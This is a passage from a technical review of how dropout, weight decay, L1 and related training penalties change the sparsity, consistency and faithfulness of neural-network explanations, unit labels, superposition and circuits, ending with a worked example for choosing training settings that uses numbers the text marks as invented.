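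They trained EfficientNet-B0, an image network, on Imagenette. The table includes DiffROAR, which tests whether the map ranks useful pixels highly. It compares new networks trained without the highest-ranked pixels to new networks trained without the lowest-ranked pixels, and a higher score is better.

| Penalty on the map | Gini index | Accuracy | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.465 | 89.0% | 1.81 |
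| L1, ε = 0.01 | 0.567 | 90.5% | 2.95 |
| L1, ε = 0.05 | 0.620 | 84.1% | 2.12 |
| L1, ε = 0.10 | 0.655 | 78.9% | 1.97 |
| Elastic net, strengths 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.574 | 87.7% | 3.24 |
| Group, ε = 1.00 | 0.527 | 83.8% | 0.40 |

The mildest L1 setting made the maps sparser without reducing accuracy. Stronger settings made them sparser still but sharply reduced accuracy. All the networks used weight decay of 0.0001, so the maps in the first row were diffuse even with ordinary regularisation.

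Gong and colleagues also tested whether the maps stayed consistent when they retrained a network with a different random seed and replaced about a tenth of the training images. Adversarial training made the two networks' maps more alike, and the elastic net version did best. They measured this by structural similarity and by the overlap of the highest-scoring 40% of pixels. The overlap is more informative, because two mostly blank maps can look similar even when they highlight different pixels. In their plots, adversarial training also made the maps more resistant to deliberate tampering with the image.

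Adding the corresponding penalty on input gradients to the ordinary training loss did not produce structured maps. This is surprising, because the duality makes the two methods nearly equivalent for small perturbations. Gong and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalised loss being hard to optimise. They judged it from a few example maps, so it does not show that gradient penalties fail in general. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a penalty on input gradients made maps much steadier, but they did not measure sparsity.

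Direct penalties have also worked on tabular data. Deep Lasso penalises input gradients so that the network relies on few columns, and in linear regression it is equivalent to the ordinary lasso. In a comparison of fully connected networks in *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023), it had an average rank of 2.33 across 12 datasets, ahead of LassoNet at 5.16. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), Erion, Janizek and colleagues instead rewarded a high Gini index across features' average attributions, which they computed with a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses many baselines. This gave a sparser model and better predictions of patient mortality from limited data.

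### Does dropout spread the map out?

Dropout on the inputs of a linear model spreads the weight across correlated inputs, so it should make attributions less sparse. Image networks usually apply dropout to hidden units, where its effect on the attribution map is less predictable. Several hidden units can learn to detect the same small patch of the image, which makes the network less sensitive to losing any one of them. The prediction then depends on more units without depending on more pixels.

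*The Overfocusing Bias of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bertoin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) begins with the observation that Grad-CAM maps narrow during training. The maps of a VGG11 network, an older convolutional design, covered most of the main object early in training but only small details later, while the gap between training and test performance grew.

To counter this, the researchers developed saliency-guided dropout, which removes the most important features instead of random ones. It scores each activation in the last convolutional layer by multiplying its value by its gradient, and sets negative results to zero. It then removes the highest-scoring 1% and trains the network to classify the image from the rest. In VGG16, a deeper version, this removes about 250 of 25,000 activations.

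The main comparison on ImageNet photographs also included a VGG16 network with ordinary dropout. "Area" is the average share of the map scoring at least half the maximum. A "hit" means a box drawn around that part of the map overlaps well with the annotated box around the object.

| Training | Area | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Saliency-guided dropout | 0.14 | 0.83 |

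Ordinary dropout widened the maps, as expected, but both areas were so small that, because of rounding, the real increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to fivefold. Only the guided version had a large effect, so its results do not show what ordinary dropout does.

Accuracy may explain part of the difference. In the same paper's tests on ImageNet without data augmentation, VGG16 was 39% accurate with no dropout, 47% with ordinary dropout and 59% with the guided version. The hit rate also favours wide maps. If a network recognised a dog from its face alone, a faithful map would count as a miss, because a box around the face covers too little of the dog.

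The narrowing may be specific to convolutional networks. Bertoin and colleagues did not see it to the same degree in their first experiments with a vision transformer.

### Is a sparser map a better one?

A sparse map can leave out evidence that would determine the network's output if the highlighted evidence were removed. Suppose a lender's network calculates a risk score as the larger of two inputs, $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$, where $x_1$ reflects debt and $x_2$ missed payments. For an applicant with values of 1 and 0.9, the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also attributes the whole score to debt. An applicant who relied on this map and paid off the debt would still have a risk score of 0.9.

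The Shapley values with the same baseline are 0.55 for debt and 0.45 for missed payments, so the applicant can see the second problem from this less sparse explanation. If the network used only debt, $f=x_1$, the gradient would again be (1, 0), and paying off the debt would bring the score to zero. The sparse gradient map is the same for both networks, so the applicant cannot tell from it whether a second reason exists.

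Whether sparsity looks like an improvement also depends on which regions of an image count as relevant. Gong and colleagues tested their method on artificial images in which some regions showed where an object was and others distinguished its class. When they counted both kinds of region, the L1 version lowered recall, the share of the relevant area that the map covered, from 9.9% to 6.4%. When they counted only the distinguishing regions, it raised recall from 44% to 65% and precision from 16% to 31%.

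Their results on photographs also suggest that a map can be too sparse, because DiffROAR fell as stronger L1 penalties made the maps sparser. Someone who wants a short explanation should therefore also remove the highlighted inputs and run the network again, preferably one trained on inputs with parts missing. If the prediction stays the same, the inputs left out of the map also contain enough evidence for it.

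## What do the penalties do to units and features inside the network?

An explanation can also describe what each hidden unit in a network responds to, which features a layer stores and how these parts connect. Dropout made the units of an image network easier to label in one experiment and harder in another, probably because the experiments applied it to different layers. Strong weight decay reduced superposition in a toy model, but only by discarding rare features. An L1 penalty can put two unrelated features on one unit even when other units are free. The clearest gains in readability come from language models trained with a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, a limit that none of the standard penalties imposes.

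### Which concepts do single units detect?

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed a test of whether a unit detects something that people have a word for. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. For each convolutional unit, they found the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared the marked regions M with the labelled regions L for each concept, over the whole dataset:

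$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area where }M\text{ and }L\text{ overlap}}{\text{area covered by }M\text{ or }L\text{ or both}}$$

If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, lamps cover 200 and the two overlap on 60, the unit's score for "lamp" is 60/240 = 0.25. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04. If it scores above 0.04 for several concepts, its label is the one with the highest score. The threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds rank networks in the same order. They measure a layer by counting the different concepts that have at least one detector.

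The number of concepts that have a detector can change while accuracy stays almost the same. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. After the rotation, 80% fewer concepts had a detector. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it. When the researchers retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

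Bau and colleagues tested dropout on an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of places, which normally has dropout in its fully connected layers. Training without it lowered accuracy only from 50.0% to 49.2%, but the last convolutional layer had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Three networks trained with dropout from different random initial weights had similar numbers of detectors, so the difference is probably not due to chance, although they trained only one network without dropout.

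The loss of object detectors is a more reliable finding than the gain in texture detectors. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels for this layer in a similar network, the raters accepted 75% of the object labels but only 39% of the texture labels. Some of the extra "texture detectors" may therefore respond to something the labels don't cover.

### Dropout on the measured layer

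Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found what looks like the opposite. They ablated individual units by setting each one's weights and bias to zero, then measured the effect on accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places, ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class when ablated.

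They then trained a network with dropout on that layer too, removing a random half of its channels in each training batch. Ablating any single unit now did much less damage to the class it affected most, and the layer had far fewer interpretable units by the Network Dissection test.

| | Dropout in the fully connected layers | Dropout on the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | With and without it | Added to a network that already had it in the fully connected layers |
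| Effect of dropout on accuracy | 49.2% to 50.0% | 2% lower |
| Effect of dropout on the last convolutional layer | More object detectors, fewer texture detectors | Far fewer interpretable units, with class information spread across units |

The ablation result alone does not show that the units became harder to interpret. If dropout had only produced two bed detectors instead of one, ablating either would do little damage, but both would still be easy to label. However, duplication cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of interpretable units fell.

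The experiments probably got different results because they applied dropout to different layers. When dropout acts only on the fully connected layers, every convolutional unit is present at every training step, so the network can rely on one clear bed detector. Dropout on the convolutional layer removes that detector half the time, which favours spreading information about beds over other units.

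Another result supports this explanation. Adding dropout to the last convolutional layer made single units in the layer below more important to particular classes, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe as compensation. In both experiments, the layer just below the new or existing dropout had more specialised units. The evidence is indirect because one experiment counted labelled concepts in that layer and the other measured damage from ablation. The 2018 network also had more dropout in total and lower accuracy. A cleaner test would apply the same drop rate to one layer at a time and dissect every layer.

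Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation markedly reduced the number of detectors while raising accuracy to 50.5%. They suggest that, with batch normalisation, training can more easily rotate a layer's features away from its individual units. Dropout may therefore affect unit labels differently in the many later networks that use normalisation.

Neither study varied a weight penalty, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that ablating units with a larger sum of absolute weights tended to do more damage. An L1 penalty acts on this sum, but the correlation does not show whether the units left after L1 training would be easier to label.

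### Mixed units and overlapping features

A unit that fails the Network Dissection test may detect an unlabelled concept, or it may be polysemantic. Polysemantic units can occur without superposition, though researchers often take them as a sign of it. Suppose a layer has two units and stores two features, A and B. If the first unit computes A + B and the second computes A − B, both are polysemantic, but each feature can still be recovered exactly. Half the sum of the outputs is A, and half their difference is B.

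In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units. Three features can share two units if their directions lie 120° apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, the values along the other two directions are −0.5, and a rectifier at the output sets them to zero. This works if only one feature is active at a time. If two are active, both with strength 1, each reduces the other's output to 0.5.

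*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore requires evidence that feature directions are not at right angles, and that a stated method recovers more features than the layer has units, before calling something superposition. A list of unit labels provides neither, so the AlexNet results give some evidence of how dropout changes individual units but don't show whether it changes the number of features a layer stores.

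### Why dropout rewards redundancy

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network as a noisy channel. Suppose a layer can carry an amount of information C, and dropout at rate p acts on each of N layers. If the network stores everything only once, each layer loses a fraction p of what is left. If it stores information redundantly, later layers can repair the losses, and the limit is the capacity of a single layer with dropout:

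$$\text{without redundancy: } C(1-p)^N\qquad\qquad\text{with error correction: } C(1-p)$$

At a drop rate of 0.2 over five layers, 33% of the capacity remains under the first formula and 80% under the second. At a rate of 0.5, the figures are 3% and 50%. Training with dropout therefore strongly favours storing information redundantly, and this effect grows with depth.

A network can copy a feature to several units, so redundancy doesn't have to make units polysemantic. But mixing features across units can protect them better than copying does. An example is a layer of four units with a drop rate of 0.5, assuming that the next layers can detect which units are missing.

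| What the four units carry | Features stored | Units that mix features | Chance that A and B can both be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 4 | 0 | 25% |
| A, A, B, B | 2 | 0 | 56% |
| A, B, A + B, A − B | 2 | 2 | 69% |

Any two surviving units in the last row are enough to work out both A and B, whereas the two survivors in the second row might both carry A. The layer in the last row is the most robust to dropout, but it is also the hardest to label unit by unit, and it stores half as many features as the first. Dropout can therefore increase the number of polysemantic units while reducing the number of features.

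Marshall and Kirchner looked for redundancy in trained networks by measuring how the variance in a layer's activations is distributed over directions. They ranked the directions by variance and fitted a power law, in which the variance of the kth direction is proportional to $k^{\alpha}$. With α = −1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = −2 it has a hundredth. A steeper fall means the variance is concentrated in fewer independent directions, so the activations are more redundant.

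In image autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, training with higher drop rates generally made the variances fall more steeply. With more dropout, the fall in the middle and late layers was also closer to a step, which is typical of error-correcting codes. Random projections of the activations captured more of the variation in the input as the drop rate rose.

These measurements support the claim about redundancy but not, on their own, the claim about polysemantic units. A layer whose units carried A, A, B, B would also use fewer directions than one that carried four features, even though none of its units would be polysemantic. Marshall and Kirchner also leave open whether a more redundant code might be easier to interpret by looking at the whole layer instead of one unit at a time.

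### Counting the features that remain

Researchers need to separate overlapping features to count them. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It commonly uses an L1 penalty on the feature activations, not on the weights, to keep most of these activations at zero.

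Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turned the output of a sparse autoencoder into a count. If $p_i$ is feature i's share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of *effective features* is

$$F=e^{H},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. F divided by the number of units measures superposition, and a value above 1 means that the layer stores more effective features than it has units. On toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

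They then trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units at drop rates from 0 to 0.9. The networks learned three parity tasks, each of which was to tell whether four particular bits contained an odd number of ones. As the drop rate rose, the number of effective features fell steadily by up to 50%. Narrow networks lost features sharply, while wide ones were less sensitive to the drop rate.

Bereska and colleagues propose that each feature takes up more units under dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. This explanation is consistent with the stronger effect in narrow networks, which have the least spare capacity, and with the four-unit example, in which redundancy halves the number of features. Bereska and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

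Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so another possible explanation is that some networks stored fewer features because they had not learned the tasks. Parity is especially hard for a network with dropout, because the parity of four bits depends on all four together, and Lengerich and colleagues showed that dropout suppresses such high-order interactions most strongly. Comparing networks at equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

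F can also fall without any feature disappearing, if a few features come to dominate the activation. And the sparse autoencoder may miss features that share units. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless very few are active at once. In one example, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two share a unit with opposite signs. The autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. For that input alone, the effective count would be 1.8 instead of 2.9. If dropout makes units more polysemantic, an autoencoder could therefore recover fewer features even if the network still had the same number.

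Fewer features would not necessarily mean better explanations. Adversarial training gave some of the clearest gradient maps in Adebayo and colleagues' protein experiment, but Bereska and colleagues found that it could raise the number of effective features in wide networks on simple tasks. It lowered the number in narrow networks or on harder tasks.

### Language models trained without dropout

If dropout leads a network to store information redundantly, a single fact should be harder to change, because editing one copy leaves the others in place. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) provides some evidence for this by comparing language models trained with and without dropout in a single pass through the training text.

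The models without dropout did better on all three measures of ability: next-word prediction, a grammar test called BLiMP, and question answering after fine-tuning. They also did better than models with dropout only at the beginning of training. At sufficient scale, they were easier to edit with MEND, which uses a small trained network to turn a desired correction into a change in the language model's weights.

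The paper suggests that dropout spreads knowledge out and leaves several independent copies of each fact. This agrees with Marshall and Kirchner's argument, but the editing test does not locate the copies, and a less capable model might be harder to edit for other reasons. To test the idea directly, researchers could find the parts of each model that recall a particular fact, remove them one at a time, and count how many removals it takes for the model to lose the fact.

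The result is useful to someone who wants to interpret a language model, because training without dropout in this setting improved accuracy and probably also made knowledge easier to locate.

### Weight decay removes rare features

Weight decay affects superposition in a different way. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a toy model that compresses n features into a much smaller number m of dimensions and then tries to restore them:

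$$h=W^\top x,\qquad y=\text{ReLU}(Wh+b)$$

Each row of W is the direction for one feature. The row's length is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if the model ignores it. Some features occur much more often than others, as some words do in a language.

In one set of experiments, models with 10 to 100 dimensions had 1,000 features to represent. With large weight decay, they represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions, but with small or negative decay they represented nearly all 1,000 in overlapping directions. Negative decay here means an update that pulls every row of the weight matrix towards length 1, so the contrast is partly between ordinary decay and a push in the opposite direction. The effect held for many distributions of feature frequency.

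This is because rare features contribute little to the loss. When a feature is present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 2, with an average square of 4/3, so ignoring a feature that occurs with probability p adds 4p/3 to the loss. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank and one feature is active on average, ignoring the most common of the 1,000 features adds about 0.18, while ignoring the rarest adds about 0.0002. Weight decay shrinks both features' rows by the same fraction at each step, but only the common feature affects the loss enough for training to offset this shrinkage.

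The features that remain are easier to separate. When ν features share m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

or more, where 0 means that the directions are at right angles and 1 that they coincide. For 1,000 features in 50 dimensions this is about 0.14, and for 50 features it is 0.

Weight decay thus makes a layer cleaner, but the layer represents fewer features. Someone looking for a rare but important feature, such as a sign of an unusual disease, may not find it because the network no longer represents it. The model also performs worse. Among toy models with the same number of dimensions, those with stronger superposition had lower loss, and Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that developers might want to encourage superposition to make models more efficient.

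The toy model does not show how much weight decay a real language model would need for weak superposition. A strength of 0.1, typical for large language models, was enough in the toy model. Yet Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They examined each model's output layer and treated the tokens (the words and word fragments in its vocabulary) as the features.

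They suggest that the loss function may explain this. A language model must assign low probability to every token that does not fit the context, so giving even a rare token a direction that points away from that context lowers the loss. In the toy model, the easiest option is to ignore a rare feature. Normalisation, which the toy model lacks, may also play a part because it can cancel the effect of shrinking weights.

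### How an L1 penalty can merge unrelated features

An L1 penalty leaves each unit with few connections, which can give units one meaning each but can also give a unit several. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2023) shows that regularisation or noise inside the network can leave two unrelated features on one unit, even when the layer has enough units for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues call this *incidental* polysemanticity because the task does not require it.

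Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a small autoencoder with n features and m hidden units, where m is at least n. Each training example contains exactly one feature, so the hidden activations are that feature's weights. The L1 penalty on the activations is therefore the same as an L1 penalty on the weights.

Training begins with small random weights from each feature to every hidden unit. Two forces then act on a positive weight w of feature i. The reconstruction error makes it grow in proportion to its size, and the penalty pulls it down by a fixed amount. Apart from constant factors, and ignoring the other features for now, its rate of change is

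$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)\,w-\lambda$$

where $\lVert W_i\rVert$ is the length of the feature's list of weights. Weights above the threshold $\lambda/(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)$ grow and those below it shrink. Suppose λ = 0.01 and $\lVert W_i\rVert^2=0.9$, so that the threshold is 0.1. A weight of 0.3 then grows at a rate of 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at 0.005. As the small weights disappear, the length moves closer to 1 and the threshold rises, which eliminates the next smallest. In the end one unit carries the whole feature, usually the unit that happened to have the largest weight at the start.

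A second feature goes through the same process and has a 1/m chance of starting with its largest weight on the same unit. If it does, and the two weights have the same sign, each feature triggers the other's output. The resulting error shrinks both weights towards zero until at least one reaches it.

If the two features' weights have opposite signs, there is no error to correct. Suppose the unit's weight is 1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes. A dog gives the unit an activation of 1, so the output for "dog" is 1 and the output for "aeroplane" is −1, which the rectifier turns into 0. An aeroplane gives an activation of −1, so the output for "aeroplane" is 1 and the output for "dog" becomes 0. The two features therefore stay on the same unit permanently, even if other units are empty.

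There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the 1/m collisions have opposite signs. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m}\approx\frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, this gives about 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 units and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula. The layer would need more than 16,000 units to bring the expected number below one, so widening it is an inefficient remedy. The researchers suggest splitting a polysemantic unit into two copies, adding a little noise to each and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature, but they do not report testing this.

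An L2 penalty does not cause this problem, because it treats all rotations of the hidden layer alike and does not tend to concentrate a feature on one unit. But without L1, each feature in this model generally spreads over many units, and none of them has a clear meaning of its own.

A reader of the preliminary report objected that the result probably depends on two features never occurring together. If a picture contained both a dog and an aeroplane, the two contributions would cancel, and the model would detect neither. Training on such pictures would push the network to separate the features. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They also note that L1 penalties are not very common in modern networks, and that other factors, such as the activation function, may similarly concentrate features on single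 units. It is still unknown how many of the polysemantic units in real networks arise by accident.

### Weight decay and the circuit for modular addition

Labels for units don't explain how a network computes its answer, so researchers look for circuits, which are sets of units and connections that carry out a particular task. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best understood circuits, found in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 after 112, just as hours start again on a clock.

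The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds numbers by combining their rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 correspond to 270° and 150°, which add up to 420°, or 60° past a full turn, so the answer is 2. The network does this with sines and cosines, using identities such as

$$\cos(\omega(a+b))=\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)-\sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

for a few values of the frequency ω. It then gives the highest score to the answer whose angle matches.

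This network showed *grokking*, meaning that it fitted its training examples early but began to answer new ones correctly only much later. Nanda and colleagues found that the network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the circuit for rotation while keeping the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. Weight decay drives this last phase. Once both mechanisms answer the training examples correctly, the network needs only one of them, and the general rule takes less total weight than storing every example separately.

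Bereska and colleagues' results fit this account. They found that the number of effective features dropped sharply when a different small network, which learned addition modulo 53, began to generalise. The drop alone does not show that weight decay was responsible.

Here weight decay makes a network easier to interpret by removing a second mechanism that would obscure the first. This requires a task with a compact rule. Much of what a language model learns, such as names and dates, cannot be reduced to a rule. For such facts, the toy model of superposition suggests that strong weight decay would make the network lose the rare ones rather than represent them more clearly.

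### A hard limit on nonzero weights

Researchers at OpenAI obtained readable circuits in transformer language models by directly limiting the number of connections (Gao and colleagues, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, so that most weights were exactly zero.

An L1 penalty shrinks the weights that survive, whereas a limit on the number of nonzero weights leaves them unchanged. If the weights are 3, 1 and 0.2, an L1 penalty strong enough to subtract 0.5 from each would leave 2.5, 0.5 and 0, so it weakens the useful connections as it removes the useless one. A limit of two nonzero weights would leave 3, 1 and 0. The limit also fixes the number of connections in advance, while with L1 the experimenter has to find a λ that gives roughly the desired number. In a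 network with normalisation layers, training can also lower an L1 penalty just by shrinking all the weights, but shrinking them doesn't change how many are nonzero.

Gao and colleagues measured readability by searching for the smallest circuit that could still perform each of a set of simple tasks. On average, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar loss on the training text.

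A small circuit is a good explanation only if the network uses it. Removing the circuit's few units while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary for these tasks as well as sufficient. Sparser weights also led to sparser activations in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, which left fewer active values to interpret at once.

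Image networks trained with L1 still used most of their inputs, so sparse weights alone did not guarantee small circuits. A circuit for one task can be small even if the whole network uses every input, because the circuit includes only the connections that matter for that task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. In a dense model, one weight may do different things in many circuits, which makes its function hard to identify. The study tested a weight-sparse model trained on computer code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an interpretation that passed the study's checks, a far larger fraction than in the dense models.

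These models are specially trained, and the limit on their weights makes them somewhat worse at modelling language. To apply the method to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations. The training requires mixtures of sparse and dense layers to still predict text well. If the translation is accurate, researchers can study a computation in the sparse model and then check whether the dense model performs it in the same way.

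## How should training settings be chosen when explanations matter?

No drop rate or penalty strength improves explanations in every network, so anyone who needs good explanations should compare several settings on their own network and data. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the quality of a saliency map, but it can rule out bad settings. A practical procedure has five steps:

1. Decide which property of the explanation matters most for its use.
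2. Train a grid of settings, with several random seeds for each.
3. Discard every setting whose accuracy falls outside a margin fixed in advance.
4. Measure the property in the remaining networks and compare the results with those of random maps.
5. Choose the best setting, confirm the choice with new seeds and report all the results.

*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes a similar method called accuracy-constrained selection. The experimenter first decides how many points of accuracy a deployment can acceptably lose, then chooses the setting within that limit with the best explanation score on other datasets. Fixing the limit first prevents anyone from raising it later to include a setting they prefer.

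Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models of six kinds on house-price data and another 85 on wine-quality data. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15% of the best and compared their explanations with random ones. The pool included neural networks with different amounts of regularisation, but none of these networks came within the 15% margin. The study is therefore a precedent for applying an accuracy margin to a pool of models, but it gives no evidence about dropout or weight penalties.

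An explanation method can also hide differences between models. With LIME, the top feature was the same for nearly all of the 27 remaining wine models, but with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, it differed between models in about 12% of pairs. Some agreement may come from the explanation method, so it is worth using two methods to measure how consistent explanations are across retrained models.

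### Which property should come first?

| Use of the explanation | Property to put first |
|---|---|
| Checking whether a prediction depends on something it should not, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray | Faithfulness |
| Choosing genes or molecules for further study | Retraining consistency |
| Explaining decisions to people who could alter the input slightly | Perturbation robustness |
| Searching for patterns of a known kind, such as DNA motifs | Ground-truth recovery, tested on synthetic data |
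| Giving a busy reader a short list of reasons | Attribution sparsity |

Faithfulness has to reach a minimum in every case. A map that does not reflect the network can still be steady, repeatable and short.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a company uses a small convolutional network to detect faulty pumps from recordings of their vibration. It retrains the network every month, and its technicians complain that the explanations keep highlighting different parts of the same recording. The company's first priority is therefore to keep explanations consistent when it retrains the network.

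The example uses three penalty strengths, three drop rates and five seeds, which makes 45 runs. Settings are acceptable if their average accuracy is no more than one percentage point below the best, a limit set in advance. To check faithfulness, the highest-ranked tenth of the points in each recording is replaced with average values, and the fall in predicted probability is measured. The test is then repeated with a random tenth. All the numbers in the table are invented.

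| λ | Drop rate | Accuracy | Fall, top-ranked points | Fall, random points | Retraining consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.2% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 91.8% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 91.0% | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 92.1% | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.0005 | 0.1 | 91.7% | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 0.0005 | 0.3 | 90.7% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 91.3% | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
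| 0.005 | 0.1 | 90.4% | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 0.005 | 0.3 | 88.6% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The best accuracy is 92.1%, so the cut-off is 91.1% and five settings remain. The company chooses the one with the highest consistency, λ = 0.0005 with a drop rate of 0.1. Its consistency is 0.70, compared with 0.52 for the most accurate setting, and its accuracy is 0.4 points lower. The strongest regularisation has the most consistent maps of all, but it makes 44% more errors than the most accurate setting.

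The chosen setting also passes the faithfulness check, because removing top-ranked points harms the network's predictions much more than removing random ones. The company should not rank the settings by their deletion scores, because these also depend on how many inputs each network relies on. If faithfulness were the main property, the company would need to normalise the scores for each network.

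Retraining consistency needs a baseline too. Maps with random scores would have a correlation of about zero, but two networks' maps might correlate because both highlight the middle of every recording. The company can test for this by correlating the maps of different recordings. If that correlation were 0.60, most of the apparent agreement would not depend on the individual recording.

Five seeds give ten pairs of networks, but each network appears in four of the pairs, so the ten correlations are not independent. The best of several noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck. The company therefore trains new networks with the chosen setting and the runner-up, using five new seeds for each. If the two settings now score 0.67 and 0.60, the company keeps its choice. The company measures the final results on recordings it did not use to choose the setting.

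To save computing time, the company could start with two seeds per setting, drop the settings that are clearly too inaccurate, and train three more seeds for each of the others. If five settings remained, this would take 33 runs instead of 45. In a network with normalisation layers, changing λ also changes the effective learning rate. This doesn't affect which setting to choose, but it would matter if the company wanted to claim that smaller weights had caused the improvement.

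The company should report all nine settings, along with the margin, the seeds, the optimiser, the learning rate and the layers that had dropout. It should also describe the explanation method precisely. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist and identify five choices that can change an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, how the method perturbs inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through the layers.

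### Where to start the grid

Experiments support only a few starting values. Dropout rates of 0 and 0.1 are a good first comparison for consistency across retraining, because most of the gain in Fortelny and Bock's biologically structured network for T cells came from raising the rate from 0 to 0.1. Weight decay of 0.0005 to 0.005 improved robustness to perturbation in Dombrowski and colleagues' small CIFAR-10 network, which had no normalisation layers. Löffler and colleagues' results suggest only an upper limit for L1, since their time-series network failed to learn the FordA engine data at 0.05.

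If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, it makes sense to extend the grid in that direction, but only while accuracy stays within the margin. A penalty strong enough to reduce accuracy may make maps steadier or simpler because it stops the network from using evidence that is real but hard to learn.

### The order of checks

The company also needs an explanation method that works on its network. Löffler and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and running the parameter-randomisation test first, because the other scores mean little for a map that does not reflect the network.

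Class sensitivity and perturbation robustness come next. Class sensitivity compares the map for the most likely class with the map for the least likely one. If the two look alike, the map does not show why the network preferred one class. The test is less informative with only two classes, because evidence for one is evidence against the other and the maps tend to be opposites. A map's robustness to small input changes should be judged together with the network's, since the map ought to change if the prediction does. Robustness can also be slow to compute, and on one dataset the calculation hit a 12-day time limit.

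The last checks are whether examples of the same class get similar maps and whether the maps fall on the labelled part of the input. If a faithful map highlights something outside the labelled part, the network may have learned a shortcut or the label may be wrong. If the map is not faithful, good scores on these checks can hide such problems. Clean-looking maps can hide them too, so they are not a good reason to choose a training setting.

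On the FordB engine data, Löffler and colleagues used these checks to narrow down the explanation methods for a temporal convolutional network. Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and LRP failed the randomisation test, and Kernel SHAP had poor faithfulness. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LIME ranked highest at this stage. They then rejected Integrated Gradients for its lower class sensitivity and kept the gradient and LIME.

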